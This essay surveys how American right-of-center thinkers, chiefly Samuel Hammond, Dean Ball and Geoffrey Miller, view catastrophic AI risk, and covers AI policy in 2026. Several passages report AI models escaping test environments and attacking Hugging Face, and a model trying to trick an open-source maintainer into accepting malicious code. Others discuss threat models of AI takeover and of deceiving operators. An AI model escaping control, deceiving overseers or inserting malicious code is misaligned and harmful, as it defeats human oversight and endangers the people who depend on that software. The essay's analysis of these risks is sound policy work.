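# Right-of-center thinkers and AI catastrophic risk in the United States

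## How the American right divides over AI, and why some say AI safety belongs there

The American right has no common position on artificial intelligence (AI). Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits, have strongly influenced President Donald Trump's second administration. Others on the right think advanced AI could do grave harm on a large scale. They include the economist Samuel Hammond; Dean Ball, a policy writer who was the main staff drafter of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan; the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention; and the Institute for Family Studies, a research group concerned with marriage and children.

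Most people who work in AI safety, meaning research and advocacy aimed at preventing such harm, lean left. Hammond and Ball have nevertheless argued that Republicans would be more welcoming than Democrats to those most afraid of AI. Whether they are right depends partly on which harms one considers.

### The harms in dispute

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic or the failure of critical infrastructure, short of ending humanity. *Existential risk* is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. *Concentration of power* is the danger that AI lets a state, a company or a small group rule without the cooperation of most people. This could happen even if AI systems were perfectly obedient, since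 they would serve a would-be ruler well.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would outperform the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. "Doomers" are people who think superintelligence would probably be disastrous for humanity, usually because people would lose control of it.

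Ball accepts some of these dangers and doubts others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose podcast covers AI risk, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years above 80 percent but thought it unlikely that a model would turn on humanity by itself. He regards catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic, as an obviously real danger. He also worries about efforts to prevent rogue AI, because governments would have to monitor and license the world's computing power, which he thinks would greatly reduce liberty. Hammond worries most about what AI will do to the institutions of a free society. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, put the chance of extinction from superintelligence well over 50 percent. All three men call AI dangerous, but Miller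 and Ball would disagree about how strictly to regulate it.

### Four camps

The tech right consists of technology investors and founders who joined the Trump coalition around 2024 and mostly favor rapid AI development. Its best-known figure in government has been David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who served as Trump's AI czar. Zachary Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Sacks attributes AI alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. The camp is varied. In 2024, Hammond described right-wing technologists as "defensive accelerationists", people who want to speed up the technologies that protect against attack. Ball doubts that the "new tech right" is a coherent group.

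Populists on the right distrust technology companies as both large corporations and elites. They want to know who will hold the power AI confers and what will happen to ordinary workers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri spoke about AI and unemployment at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), an annual gathering of nationalist conservatives. Steve Bannon's *War Room*, a populist talk show, has given airtime to Nate Soares, a researcher who warns of extinction from AI.

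Religious and family conservatives start from human dignity, parenthood and the protection of children. The most active groups in this camp are the ERLC and the Institute for Family Studies, which also polls Republican voters on AI. Many people in the camp do not oppose AI in general. A Texas legislator and former school counselor told Transformer, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she wanted her state to keep regulation light but also to have guardrails so that "we don't beta-test on our kids".

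Classical liberals in think tanks favor markets, individual liberty and limited government, so they ask which dangers are grave enough to justify state action. They tend to prefer disclosure rules and lawsuits to licensing. Hammond works at one of these think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) in Washington. Ball was a senior fellow there until 2026, when he announced in the podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was leaving to build a policy team at OpenAI. The classical liberals have far fewer followers than the populists, but they supplied the argument that AI doomers belong on the right.

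### The argument for a Republican home

Hammond made the case before the 2024 election in *The EA Case for Trump 2024*. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Much of the essay is about drug prices, housing and immigration. The passage on AI starts from the political scientists Matt Grossman and David Hopkins's claim that the Democratic Party is a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party is the vehicle of an ideological movement. On this view, Democratic leaders win support by promising specific policies to specific groups, while Republican leaders win it by professing broad values.

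Hammond argued that the risks of AGI were still mostly theoretical, and that a party moved by ideas can respond to a theoretical risk more easily than a party moved by interests. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's program to speed COVID-19 vaccines into production. He wrote that no lobby had asked for a vaccine preparedness policy and that it came from the libertarian economists on Trump's staff. He expected Democratic interest groups to steer AI policy toward concerns about bias and discrimination and to resist the structural reforms that AI would require. He added that each part of the Republican coalition already had its own reason for fear. Libertarians feared surveillance and censorship, populists feared for what it means to be human, and evangelicals, because of their beliefs about the end times, feared the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence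 advances beyond human understanding.

Ball took up the argument just after the election in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He criticized what he called "everything is everything" liberalism, the habit of using each government action to advance every other priority. His example was the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which advises companies to consult environmental groups, advocacy groups and many others about equity and the planet before they release or start using AI. Ball thought an agency with such a mandate would never get to the narrow technical questions, and that the cultural agenda had already turned many Republicans against AI safety as a whole. He wrote that a Republican administration could instead hire good technical people, let them work, and form partnerships with the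 frontier companies. He called this an opportunity but did not predict that it would happen.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded after he had left the White House, Ball added two premises. The first was that Democrats and Republicans trust different authorities. Democrats, he said, look to universities and the established press for confirmation, and academics mostly do not yet believe that AGI is near. Republicans concluded long ago that the left had captured those institutions, so they built their own, largely online. A writer such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued online for decades that superintelligence would kill everyone, can reach them without a professor's endorsement. Ball's second premise was that progressive critics of AI despise Silicon Valley too much to believe it is about to build anything important, while people on the right readily believe that the companies are powerful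 and "are going to build terrible things".

The combined argument is that advocates of AI safety have fewer groups to win over on the right, need fewer credentials, and meet listeners who already believe half of what they have to say. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Hammond said that polls did not show voters splitting by party over AI safety, which is evidence against Republican hostility but doesn't show that Republicans are more receptive than Democrats. Operation Warp Speed was a crash program to produce vaccines, and an administration can be very good at such programs without wanting to slow down a favored industry. Hammond himself noted in his essay that Trump had called "super-duper AI" alarming and scary, but less scary than China building it first.

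Ball limits the claim. He thinks the right is a likelier home for movements such as Pause AI and Stop AI, which campaign to halt frontier development. He does not see Republicans as the natural home of bills like California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. He is describing the politics, and he opposes a pause himself. His view is also in some tension with his 2024 essay, where he described the Republican advantage as patient technical study. Voters who think the companies are summoning something monstrous want them stopped and have little reason to care about a well-drafted disclosure rule.

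### Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Miller's September 2025 talk at NatCon is the fullest attempt to put the doomers' case in conservative terms. About 1,200 people registered for the conference, including many administration staff. Miller told them that superintelligence would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He dealt with extinction quickly, because he finds many people "weirdly unconcerned" by it, and spent most of his time on what would follow if humanity survived.

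He said superintelligent tutors would teach children the values of leftist, secular programmers, and artificial companions would spoil young people for marriage. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take every job, multiply without limit and never assimilate, leaving husbands unable to support their families and every household on welfare. He said the developers, most of them atheists, were building a "sand-god" out of silicon to replace the God they had rejected. He called for a worldwide shutdown of work on superintelligence, enforced by regulation and treaty, and for a campaign to shame anyone who tries to build it.

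Miller answered the objection that China would go ahead regardless by saying that the two countries are racing off a cliff, so each gains by stopping even if the other continues. This holds only if both governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that expects to control one still has a reason to race, and Miller and most officials in Washington disagree about whether such control is possible.

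Miller posted the text of his talk on LessWrong, an online forum of the rationalist community where much of the early argument about AI extinction took place. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, wrote that he had expected to applaud an appeal to conservative values but found a talk that demonized everyone involved with AI, including safety researchers. Miller had listed rationalists among the people who look to superintelligence as a new god. Sotala feared that conservatives persuaded by Miller would discount the people who understand the problem best. Miller answered that moral stigma is the main tool available and that technical safety work often serves as "safety-washing" for the companies.

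The disagreement over tone stems from a disagreement over remedies. Insulting AI researchers does more harm if technical research can make AI safe than if only a halt will do. The talk could also undermine Miller's own purpose. He introduced it by writing that stopping reckless development should be "a human issue, not a partisan issue", yet he told the audience that AI companies were their political enemies. A treaty with China and laws that outlast one administration would need votes from the other party.

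Ball, who attended the conference, confirmed press reports of strong anti-AI feeling there. Much of it concerned matters other than extinction. Besides Hawley, who spoke about jobs, Miller listed speakers on AI censorship and on transhumanism, the ambition to remake human beings through technology. Ball doubted that the populists and Yudkowsky's followers would ever really mesh, although he thought Yudkowsky's prophetic manner would appeal to the right.

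### The Trump administration in 2026

Republicans have held the White House since January 2025, so the theory has been tested to some extent in practice. In spring 2026 the administration moved toward testing advanced models before release. Trump postponed signing an executive order planned for May 21, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. He signed a weaker version on June 2. The draft had given the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and the final order cut that to 30.

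The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets companies decide whether to take part. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House announced, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," according to the San Mateo Daily Journal article *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction.

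The testing scheme is narrow and technical, much as Ball had hoped in 2024. It covers one catastrophic risk, cyberattack, but not engineered pathogens or loss of control. The delay in May also exposes a weakness in Hammond's reasoning. If advocates need to persuade only a few people, so do their opponents, and the tech right could call the president directly.

In September the administration's tone hardened. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed him. Trump replied on September 14 that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He asked when an industry's leaders had ever before called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks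 and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

These replies draw on the same attitudes that Ball thought favored the doomers. A person who distrusts experts may listen to Yudkowsky, or may dismiss a warning because experts endorse it. A person who thinks technology companies are powerful and sly may believe they are building something terrible, or may think their talk of danger is a trick. On Ball's premises, then, the right could be persuaded either way about AI.

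Trump then softened his position but stopped short of binding rules. In late September he met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as ABC News reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and it will consult religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. A month later, in a *60 Minutes* interview that also covered Republican losses in the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working on them with Democrats. He still opposed any regulation that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters, in *Trump says AI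 risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), found it unclear how much regulation he would accept.

Ball had thought it plausible that Trump would sour on AI if his voters did. But he expected the economy to make that hard, because so much of the country's growth was coming from building data centers.

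## Samuel Hammond: AI as a threat to the institutions of a free society

Samuel Hammond is chief economist and director of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation. In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he described himself as a former "hardcore libertarian" who changed his mind after studying where property rights and religious freedom came from. He concluded that they had often developed alongside strong states. His main worry about AI is therefore that it may destroy the kind of government those freedoms depend on.

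### X-ray glasses

Hammond set out the argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays whose title borrows Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. He asks the reader to imagine that everyone has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. The glasses could help people spot a friend's cancer early, but they would also end privacy overnight, because people built their homes and chose their clothes assuming nobody could see through them. People could respond by getting used to nudity, by lining their walls and wearing lead underwear, or by having the state ban the glasses and search for hidden pairs. Hammond thinks a voluntary agreement not to use the glasses would collapse, because each person would gain by breaking it.

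Hammond argues that AI resembles the glasses because a large enough neural network can find almost any pattern in a recording. It can identify people by their walk or work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

In the second essay, Hammond connects this to the size of government using the economist Ronald Coase's work. Coase explained that companies exist because finding outside contractors, bargaining with them and checking their work is expensive, so hiring employees is often cheaper. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. The neighbors of a polluting factory could in theory negotiate with its owner over every ton of smoke, but there are so many of them that a tax is cheaper. If AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can negotiate and enforce agreements at almost no cost, today's governments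 lose some of their reasons to exist.

Cheap monitoring would also let the state see far more than it does now. Hammond expects people to demand this, because the threat from a few dangerous people can lead to restrictions on everyone. After nineteen hijackers attacked the United States in 2001, every air passenger had to go through tighter security. He writes that if AI lets a lone extremist do great harm, more and more shared places may operate like airports. He calls the extreme case an "AI Leviathan", a state that keeps order by watching everyone, as China's government tries to do.

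He thought the United States was more likely to take the second path. The Fifth Amendment would stop prosecutors from forcing a near-perfect AI lie detector on a suspect, but it would be hard to catch an employer who secretly analyzed an employee's face. Private organizations also adopt AI faster than agencies do. In the third essay, Hammond's default forecast was therefore a "techno-feudalist" future in which private companies gradually take over security, schooling and dispute resolution, often in gated communities. A government losing its authority would be tempted to clamp down, which could lead the country back to the first path.

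### The printing press

Hammond's evidence is mostly historical. He writes that the English Civil War of the 1640s broke out as the output of printed matter was growing rapidly. Parliament's legal control of the press all but collapsed in 1643, and religious dissenters could find one another and organize against the Church. The conflict ended with the king's execution. In the longer run, printing helped rulers keep records and build administrations, and the resulting nation-states were strong enough to protect individual rights.

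Hammond concludes from this that a mere information technology can bring down a political order. He also concludes that liberal democracy depends on a particular state of technology, so nobody should assume it will survive a large technological change. He assumes from the start that widely available AI will be at least as destabilizing as the printing press.

One analogy is not enough to support this forecast. Hammond calls the war's immediate causes "complex and manifold". The printing press was about two centuries old when the war began, so it is a poor guide to what AI will do within years. France also had presses, but it moved toward absolute monarchy. In *Ninety-five Theses on AI*, a list of short propositions from 2024, Hammond widened the comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he says also changed regimes to varying degrees. But these are the examples anyone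 would pick when looking for technologies that changed regimes. Liberal governments survived the telephone and television, which also made communication far cheaper.

The second essay cites better evidence, a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railroads and telegraph lines reached different parts of the United States at different times between 1817 and 1905. Mastrorocco and Teso used these differences to show that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. This supports the link between monitoring costs and the size of the state, but the state grew in this case, and Hammond's default forecast is that it will shrink.

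### A flood of lawful claims

In *White House Policy on AI*, his December 2023 testimony to a House oversight subcommittee, Hammond said that AI agents would probably soon file and appeal requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask federal agencies for their records. The time it takes to write requests and appeal refusals keeps their number down. If an agency that receives and answers 1,000 requests a month began receiving 5,000 because of agents, and its staff stayed the same, its backlog would grow by 4,000 a month. After a year, the backlog would take four years to clear, even if no new requests arrived.

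Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers disable a website by flooding it with traffic, except that here every request is legitimate. Courts would face the same problem if everyone had an AI lawyer. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, would face it too if AI began to discover thousands.

The government could let the court backlog grow. In Hammond's third essay, overwhelmed courts sort cases by type, and more and more disputes go to private arbitrators whose AI judges can review the evidence in an afternoon. He cites taxis as a precedent. Ride-hailing apps cut taxis' share of trips in New York City from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, he writes, and competing companies took over the job of governing the market from a public commission. However, private arbitrators do not owe their customers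 the rights that courts owe citizens.

Courts and agencies could also charge fees or limit the number of filings. Either measure would most hurt people who could never afford a lawyer and had only just gained one.

Hammond recommends that the government automate too. Software would find and release the records, which might make the government more open than before. But a government with such software could also cheaply check whether everyone was following every rule. Legislators wrote many laws expecting the police to catch only some offenders and to overlook trivial cases. Constant monitoring would make those laws much harsher without anyone voting to change them.

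Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, call this "perfect enforcement". Their example is the 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers regularly do this at empty intersections, and traffic officers can overlook it. Once software did it, regulators could see every instance, and the recall ended the practice. The three authors hope that such cases will push legislators to repair outdated laws. Partly for this reason, Hammond calls for broad deregulation in his theses, but he also writes that Congress would have to be more productive than at any time since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

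### The narrow corridor

The 2025 paper fits these possibilities into a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argued that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the power of the state and the power of society are balanced. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" and suppresses its citizens, while one too weak to keep order or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan". Both sides keep trying to gain power, so a country has to keep adjusting to stay in the corridor. For example, when factories made mass protest easier to organize in the early twentieth century, democracies responded with social insurance and collective bargaining.

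AGI could threaten a free society by making its government too strong or too weak. It would help a government watch its citizens, but also help citizens and private groups hide their money, create false identities or organize against the government. Bullock, Hammond and Krier examine AGI's effects on government at three levels.

The micro level concerns individual decisions. The Internal Revenue Service audits many poor families who claim the earned income tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. A more capable system could also check the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI for a bad decision, and a model used by many agencies could make the same mistakes in all of them.

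At the meso level, the level of the organization, one AI system might do the work of an entire agency. A handful of people would control it unless someone deliberately designed it to take in many people's decisions, and the authors consider control by so few incompatible with a free society. The macro level concerns democratic control. The government could use a "digital twin", an AI model of a citizen's political views, to learn what that citizen wants far more often than it does through elections. The authors worry that twins would be inaccurate or open to manipulation, and that people who left politics to them would lose some of their dignity as citizens.

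Bullock and colleagues recommend technologies that protect privacy and research that makes AI decisions easier to inspect. They want human officials to work alongside AI systems and elected officials to oversee both. They also call for updated antitrust law, larger public consultations, and small-scale trials of new institutions before a crisis. These recommendations are sensible but vague. The paper doesn't provide a way to measure where the corridor's edges are, so a government cannot use it to judge whether a particular surveillance program would keep the country inside them. And because AI might strengthen either side, the model is compatible with almost any outcome.

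### Can AI run a bureaucracy?

Much of this assumes that AI could do the work of officials. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi dispute that in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that criticizes the 2025 paper by name. They reject the view of bureaucracy as a machine for passing orders down from the top. They say much of an official's work is choosing between goals that nobody can measure on a single scale. A New Deal jobs agency, for example, had to divide its money between reviving the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Software can find the best answer only after someone has decided how to trade one goal against the other, which is the political question. Officials settle it by adjusting to one another at every level and revising the goals as they go.

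They add that AI models do well on typical cases and badly on rare ones, sometimes without warning, while a human official who meets a strange case can rethink the rule. They are also unsure that AI will strengthen dictators, because police states suppress open dissent and so have little data for training a model to predict it.

The argument about trade-offs would hold however capable the models became, but it answers only part of Hammond's case. AI that is good at writing claims could swamp a court even if it could not judge them. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that agencies cannot safely automate, backlogs will be harder to clear and the absent Leviathan will become more likely. Their argument is a stronger objection to the private AI judges in Hammond's third essay, which would handle unusual cases as badly as a government's software. Bullock, Hammond and Krier are also more cautious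 than the passages their critics quote suggest. They present the single vast system as one possibility and recommend keeping people in charge of judgments about values.

Farrell and Shalizi also think that ideas like these helped justify DOGE, Elon Musk's 2025 project to cut and automate federal agencies, and they cite Hammond's enthusiasm for what he called "DOGEmaxing". In his newsletter post *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell wrote that the project's supporters wanted officials to answer mainly to those at the top, while other reformers wanted them to have more freedom to respond to the public. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that DOGE had been a "huge mixed bag". He still thought that staying in the corridor would require something like DOGE, free of the usual political constraints, and he pointed to useful repairs at the Department of Health and Human Services,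 where employees could not share files with one another. On his own model, though, a reform office that answers to the president strengthens the state without increasing society's power to resist it.

### Superintelligence

Hammond thinks creating a superintelligence would be dangerous even if alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, turned out to be easy. In the theses he calls it "a direct threat to the sovereign". He doubts that AGI would become godlike overnight, because computing power is limited, but he thinks AI that improves itself could become dangerously powerful on existing hardware. He also thinks no one has to build a superintelligence. He says people could use advanced AI to cure diseases and develop fusion power without one, and that two or three American companies are driving the race.

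The third essay ends around 2045, in a private city full of rich engineers who have just finished training a superintelligence. They know the danger but want to switch it on, and no government is left that could stop them. This is why Hammond cares about the order in which the risks arrive. Early damage to institutions could decide whether anyone can prevent the later disaster. That should matter even to people who fear extinction more than he does. Miller's worldwide shutdown, for example, would need governments strong enough to enforce it.

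### From a "Manhattan Project" to a "third way"

In 2023 Hammond called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. He also discussed the idea in a 2023 interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. He later clarified that he opposed a secret government laboratory for building AGI, which he thought would be very dangerous and slower than leaving the work to companies.

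In his House testimony that December, Hammond supported the part of President Biden's executive order on AI that required safety tests and reports for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a national security law, and he thought the risks justified this. He conceded that dangerous abilities do not always track computing power, but argued that the threshold would apply only to the few companies trying to build AGI. He also wanted Congress to rebuild government "at the firmware-level", starting with how agencies buy technology and make decisions.

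In his 2024 theses, Hammond called for the same close oversight of frontier companies but for deregulation almost everywhere else, because he thought old laws in areas such as medicine and finance held AI back more than AI laws did. He also warned states against creating a patchwork of AI safety rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI risk closely, replied in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* that he too was skeptical of most regulation, but that the case for overseeing frontier companies was "overwhelming".

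By spring 2026 Hammond was describing a "third way" between a Chinese-style surveillance state and anarchy. According to The Blaze's *The third way navigating AI's knife edge*, he wanted a state strong enough to enforce property, contracts and rights but bound by law. He also thought it very fortunate that an American company, Anthropic, had been first to build a system like Mythos, which could in principle break into critical infrastructure. The lead gave the United States time to "patch up and harden" its systems before other countries caught up. That works only if the company shares what it finds, defenders make repairs faster than rivals advance, and the model stays under control in the meantime. When a host asked how much control the government had over such technology, Hammond admitted that the situation was precarious.

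Racing for a lead could also create the danger it is meant to reduce. Aza Raskin, a host of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, raised this with Hammond in 2025. Raskin said that engineers must understand aircraft better to build more powerful ones, but companies can build more powerful AI without understanding how it works. People who want to beat China therefore assume, without saying so, that the winner can control what it has built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from a similar concern, that current training methods do not produce AI agents people could trust with the capacity to disempower humanity. It proposes a treaty instead of the lead Hammond proposes. A rival that sees itself falling behind also has reason to skip safety tests or sabotage the leader.

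Hammond replied to Raskin that the largest models were "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those of two or three years before. He also said that China was racing to build automated factories and had little interest in an "AI sky god". He argued that the few actors able to build a superintelligence soon should be able to agree on limits, as countries have with nuclear weapons. On this view the United States should lead in chips, energy and useful models without trying to be first to superintelligence. These goals are hard to separate in practice, because the same companies pursue both useful models and superintelligence, and a model that can find the flaws in a whole country's software is already a step toward the systems Hammond would rather nobody built.

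Later events have undercut the first part of his answer, as he has more or less acknowledged. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, published in August 2026, he retold Goethe's poem about an enchanted broom that fetches water and will not stop, and wrote that it "captures the current state of AI alignment". OpenAI had just disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had also reported escapes. One of his examples of AI out of control was Mythos, the model that had seemed such good fortune in the spring. In British government tests, it had tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

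Hammond foresaw some of this in a 2023 scenario, in which AI agents leaked onto the internet by 2027 but alignment became easier as models grew. He still does not treat the recent escapes as the start of a takeover. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a "rogue AI", which has left its servers and is acting to evade human control. He also does not seem to have given up on an American lead, since his other recent work includes an article on strengthening export controls.

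## Dean Ball: serious risks, late regulation and the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball agrees with his former colleague Hammond that AI will change what government is. Hammond concluded from this that the state should watch frontier companies closely from the start, while Ball concluded that today's institutions are the wrong ones to set lasting rules for AI because AI may soon remake them.

In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball put the odds of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent and thought five to ten years was the most likely timing. He did not expect such a system to be all-powerful. He said AI companies have a responsibility to reduce the danger of catastrophic misuse, but he called the odds that a model would turn against humanity by itself "quite low".

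### Why he doubts that AI will go rogue

Ball's main argument was that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses, because war is expensive and destroys wealth while trade creates it. He therefore guessed that an AI that wanted power would try to create enormous economic value. But companies trade instead of stealing partly because governments punish theft, so an AI that did not expect punishment would have less reason to trade.

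He also thinks an AI takeover would be slow, because AI can do little in the physical world until people connect it to machines, and people replace machines slowly. Some American nuclear submarines, for example, will stay in service until the 2050s. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that AI could take control without an uprising. Armed forces might hand it more and more decisions to keep up with their rivals, until it ran the military and could refuse to give back control. Ball answered that, in his experience of government, the military was struggling to use AI at all.

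That answer is now out of date. The military is far from putting AI in command, but it no longer struggles to use the technology. In June 2026 Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that military adoption was one of the Action Plan's successes. He cited Project Maven, a Pentagon program that had cut missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20.

Ball gave a similar answer about AI that improves itself. Companies were already using models to help build better ones, and he expected this to speed up. He thought three things would hold it back: a shortage of computing power, diminishing returns to research, and the models' inability to pursue a big idea for weeks or months.

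In 2026 Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, publicly asked Ball why he was skeptical of existential risk when leading AI researchers were worried. Ball replied that alignment had progressed further than many researchers would have expected a decade earlier. He added that knowledge is scattered around the world and that its owners guard it. A chip factory that used AI agents, he argued, would demand guarantees that its data would not reach rival factories, so developers and customers would both limit what each agent knew. He also thought the practical returns to intelligence were very high but not infinite, and said doomers often assume they are infinite.

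His one exception was bioweapons. He thought an AI might plausibly design one that could wipe out humanity, and he admitted that people are vulnerable to this. He was reassured that the biosecurity measures he already favored would also help against it.

Ball's point about scattered knowledge is strongest against the idea of a single AI that knows everything. A system would need much less knowledge to deceive its operators or copy itself to another server. He had conceded in 2025 that if unaligned AI sought power by creating wealth, people would find it very hard to tell that world from one in which alignment had succeeded. They might then get little warning before the AI stopped benefiting from cooperation.

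### The argument for regulating late

Ball is more afraid that people will lose their place in the economy and in politics. In one future he described to Wiblin, national income is much higher but AI does nearly all the mental work. A few people collect income from the companies and legal privileges they own, and the rest get by providing personal services to one another. He compared this to the invention of farming. He thinks early farmers were worse off than hunter-gatherers, judging by height, nutrition and bone density, though he noted that historians dispute this.

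Wiblin asked how someone with these fears could oppose most attempts to govern AI. Ball replied that early rules tend to become permanent and could cause the outcome they were meant to prevent. He gave the example of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They might keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, so a law that discouraged them could concentrate power further. He added that open source might also turn out to be terrible, and he thought nobody, including himself, knew enough to choose.

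His other example was an AI that keeps learning new skills after its release. Engineers might achieve this by giving a model a huge working memory, which would not make governing it very different. Or they might build a model that constantly updates itself from everything it encounters. Regulators could then learn much less from a pre-release safety test about how the model would behave a month later.

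Ball also demands more confidence for a law than for a private decision. He will bet on his view of the future in financial markets, but he doesn't want to impose it on millions of people if he is only 60 or 70 percent sure of it. Wiblin compared this to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for himself. Ball said he distrusted his own intuitions and thought everyone should distrust theirs.

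Ball also worries about who would use the rules. He said teachers' unions, therapists and actors will fight to protect their jobs, and would try to take over any regulator that already had power over AI companies. An office founded to prevent pandemics could end up deciding whether a chatbot may tutor children. He pointed to Nevada and Illinois, which had already barred chatbots from providing mental health services.

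Wiblin's main objection was that if governments waited, a danger could arrive before legislatures and agencies had built the expertise they needed. He suggested passing rules slightly too early and then correcting them each year, as a technology company does with its products. He also doubted that the situation would ever become clear, because AI keeps changing.

Ball answered that democratic governments are supposed to react to what people want, and that the American government finds it very hard to do anything else. His answer explains why early action is difficult, but it does not show that late action will be quick enough. It also assumes that people can recover from the first disaster and learn from it, which may not be possible after an engineered pandemic.

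Ball otherwise relies heavily on lawsuits, which can respond to harms that nobody predicted, but he conceded that they work badly for the largest harms. If the damages from a pandemic would bankrupt a company several times over, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent one. He called this the "canonical argument for regulation".

Ball's position is easier to defend because he makes exceptions. He supports early action when the threat is well defined, as with quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Governments knew the danger and could develop new encryption before the machines existed. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same category. He also supports making companies disclose how they measure and reduce serious risks, because disclosure informs the public and makes the companies think harder about what they are doing. These measures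 would be useful even if AI never went rogue.

For the longer term, Ball is interested in private supervisors, which the government would license and occasionally audit. They would examine a company's practices as bank examiners do, and could warn the company about a problem before it broke any rule. Ball said he was about 65 to 70 percent happy with the idea. Companies would prefer lenient supervisors, so the system's success would depend heavily on how strictly the government audited them.

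### Two California bills

In February 2024 Ball attacked SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, in an article called "California's effort to strangle AI". He objected to the regulator that the original version would have created to oversee the frontier companies. He also thought the bill's liability provisions were premature, and he disliked its use of computing power to decide which models to cover. After late amendments he thought there was a plausible case for the bill, but he remained moderately opposed. The governor vetoed it.

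A year later he supported SB 53, the California disclosure law. It required less of companies than SB 1047, but Ball's view of the danger had also changed. Within about a month of the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding and mathematics were close. He later said that stronger versions of such models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He and the supporters of SB 1047 had also come to understand one another better.

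The episode is a fair example of late regulation working. Ball waited for better evidence, then backed a narrower law that caused much less conflict. He told Wiblin that the delay had done little harm, since there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. But this was partly luck, because his caution would have looked like a mistake if a model had caused a disaster in the intervening year.

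SB 53 still used a computing threshold, despite Ball's efforts. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, had proposed regulating companies instead of models. A law on catastrophic risk might cover any company that spent more than a billion dollars a year on developing advanced AI. Companies already track their research spending to deduct it from their taxes, so they have no reason to understate it. Regulators could then look at everything the company did, including its work on models below a computing threshold.

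### The AI Action Plan

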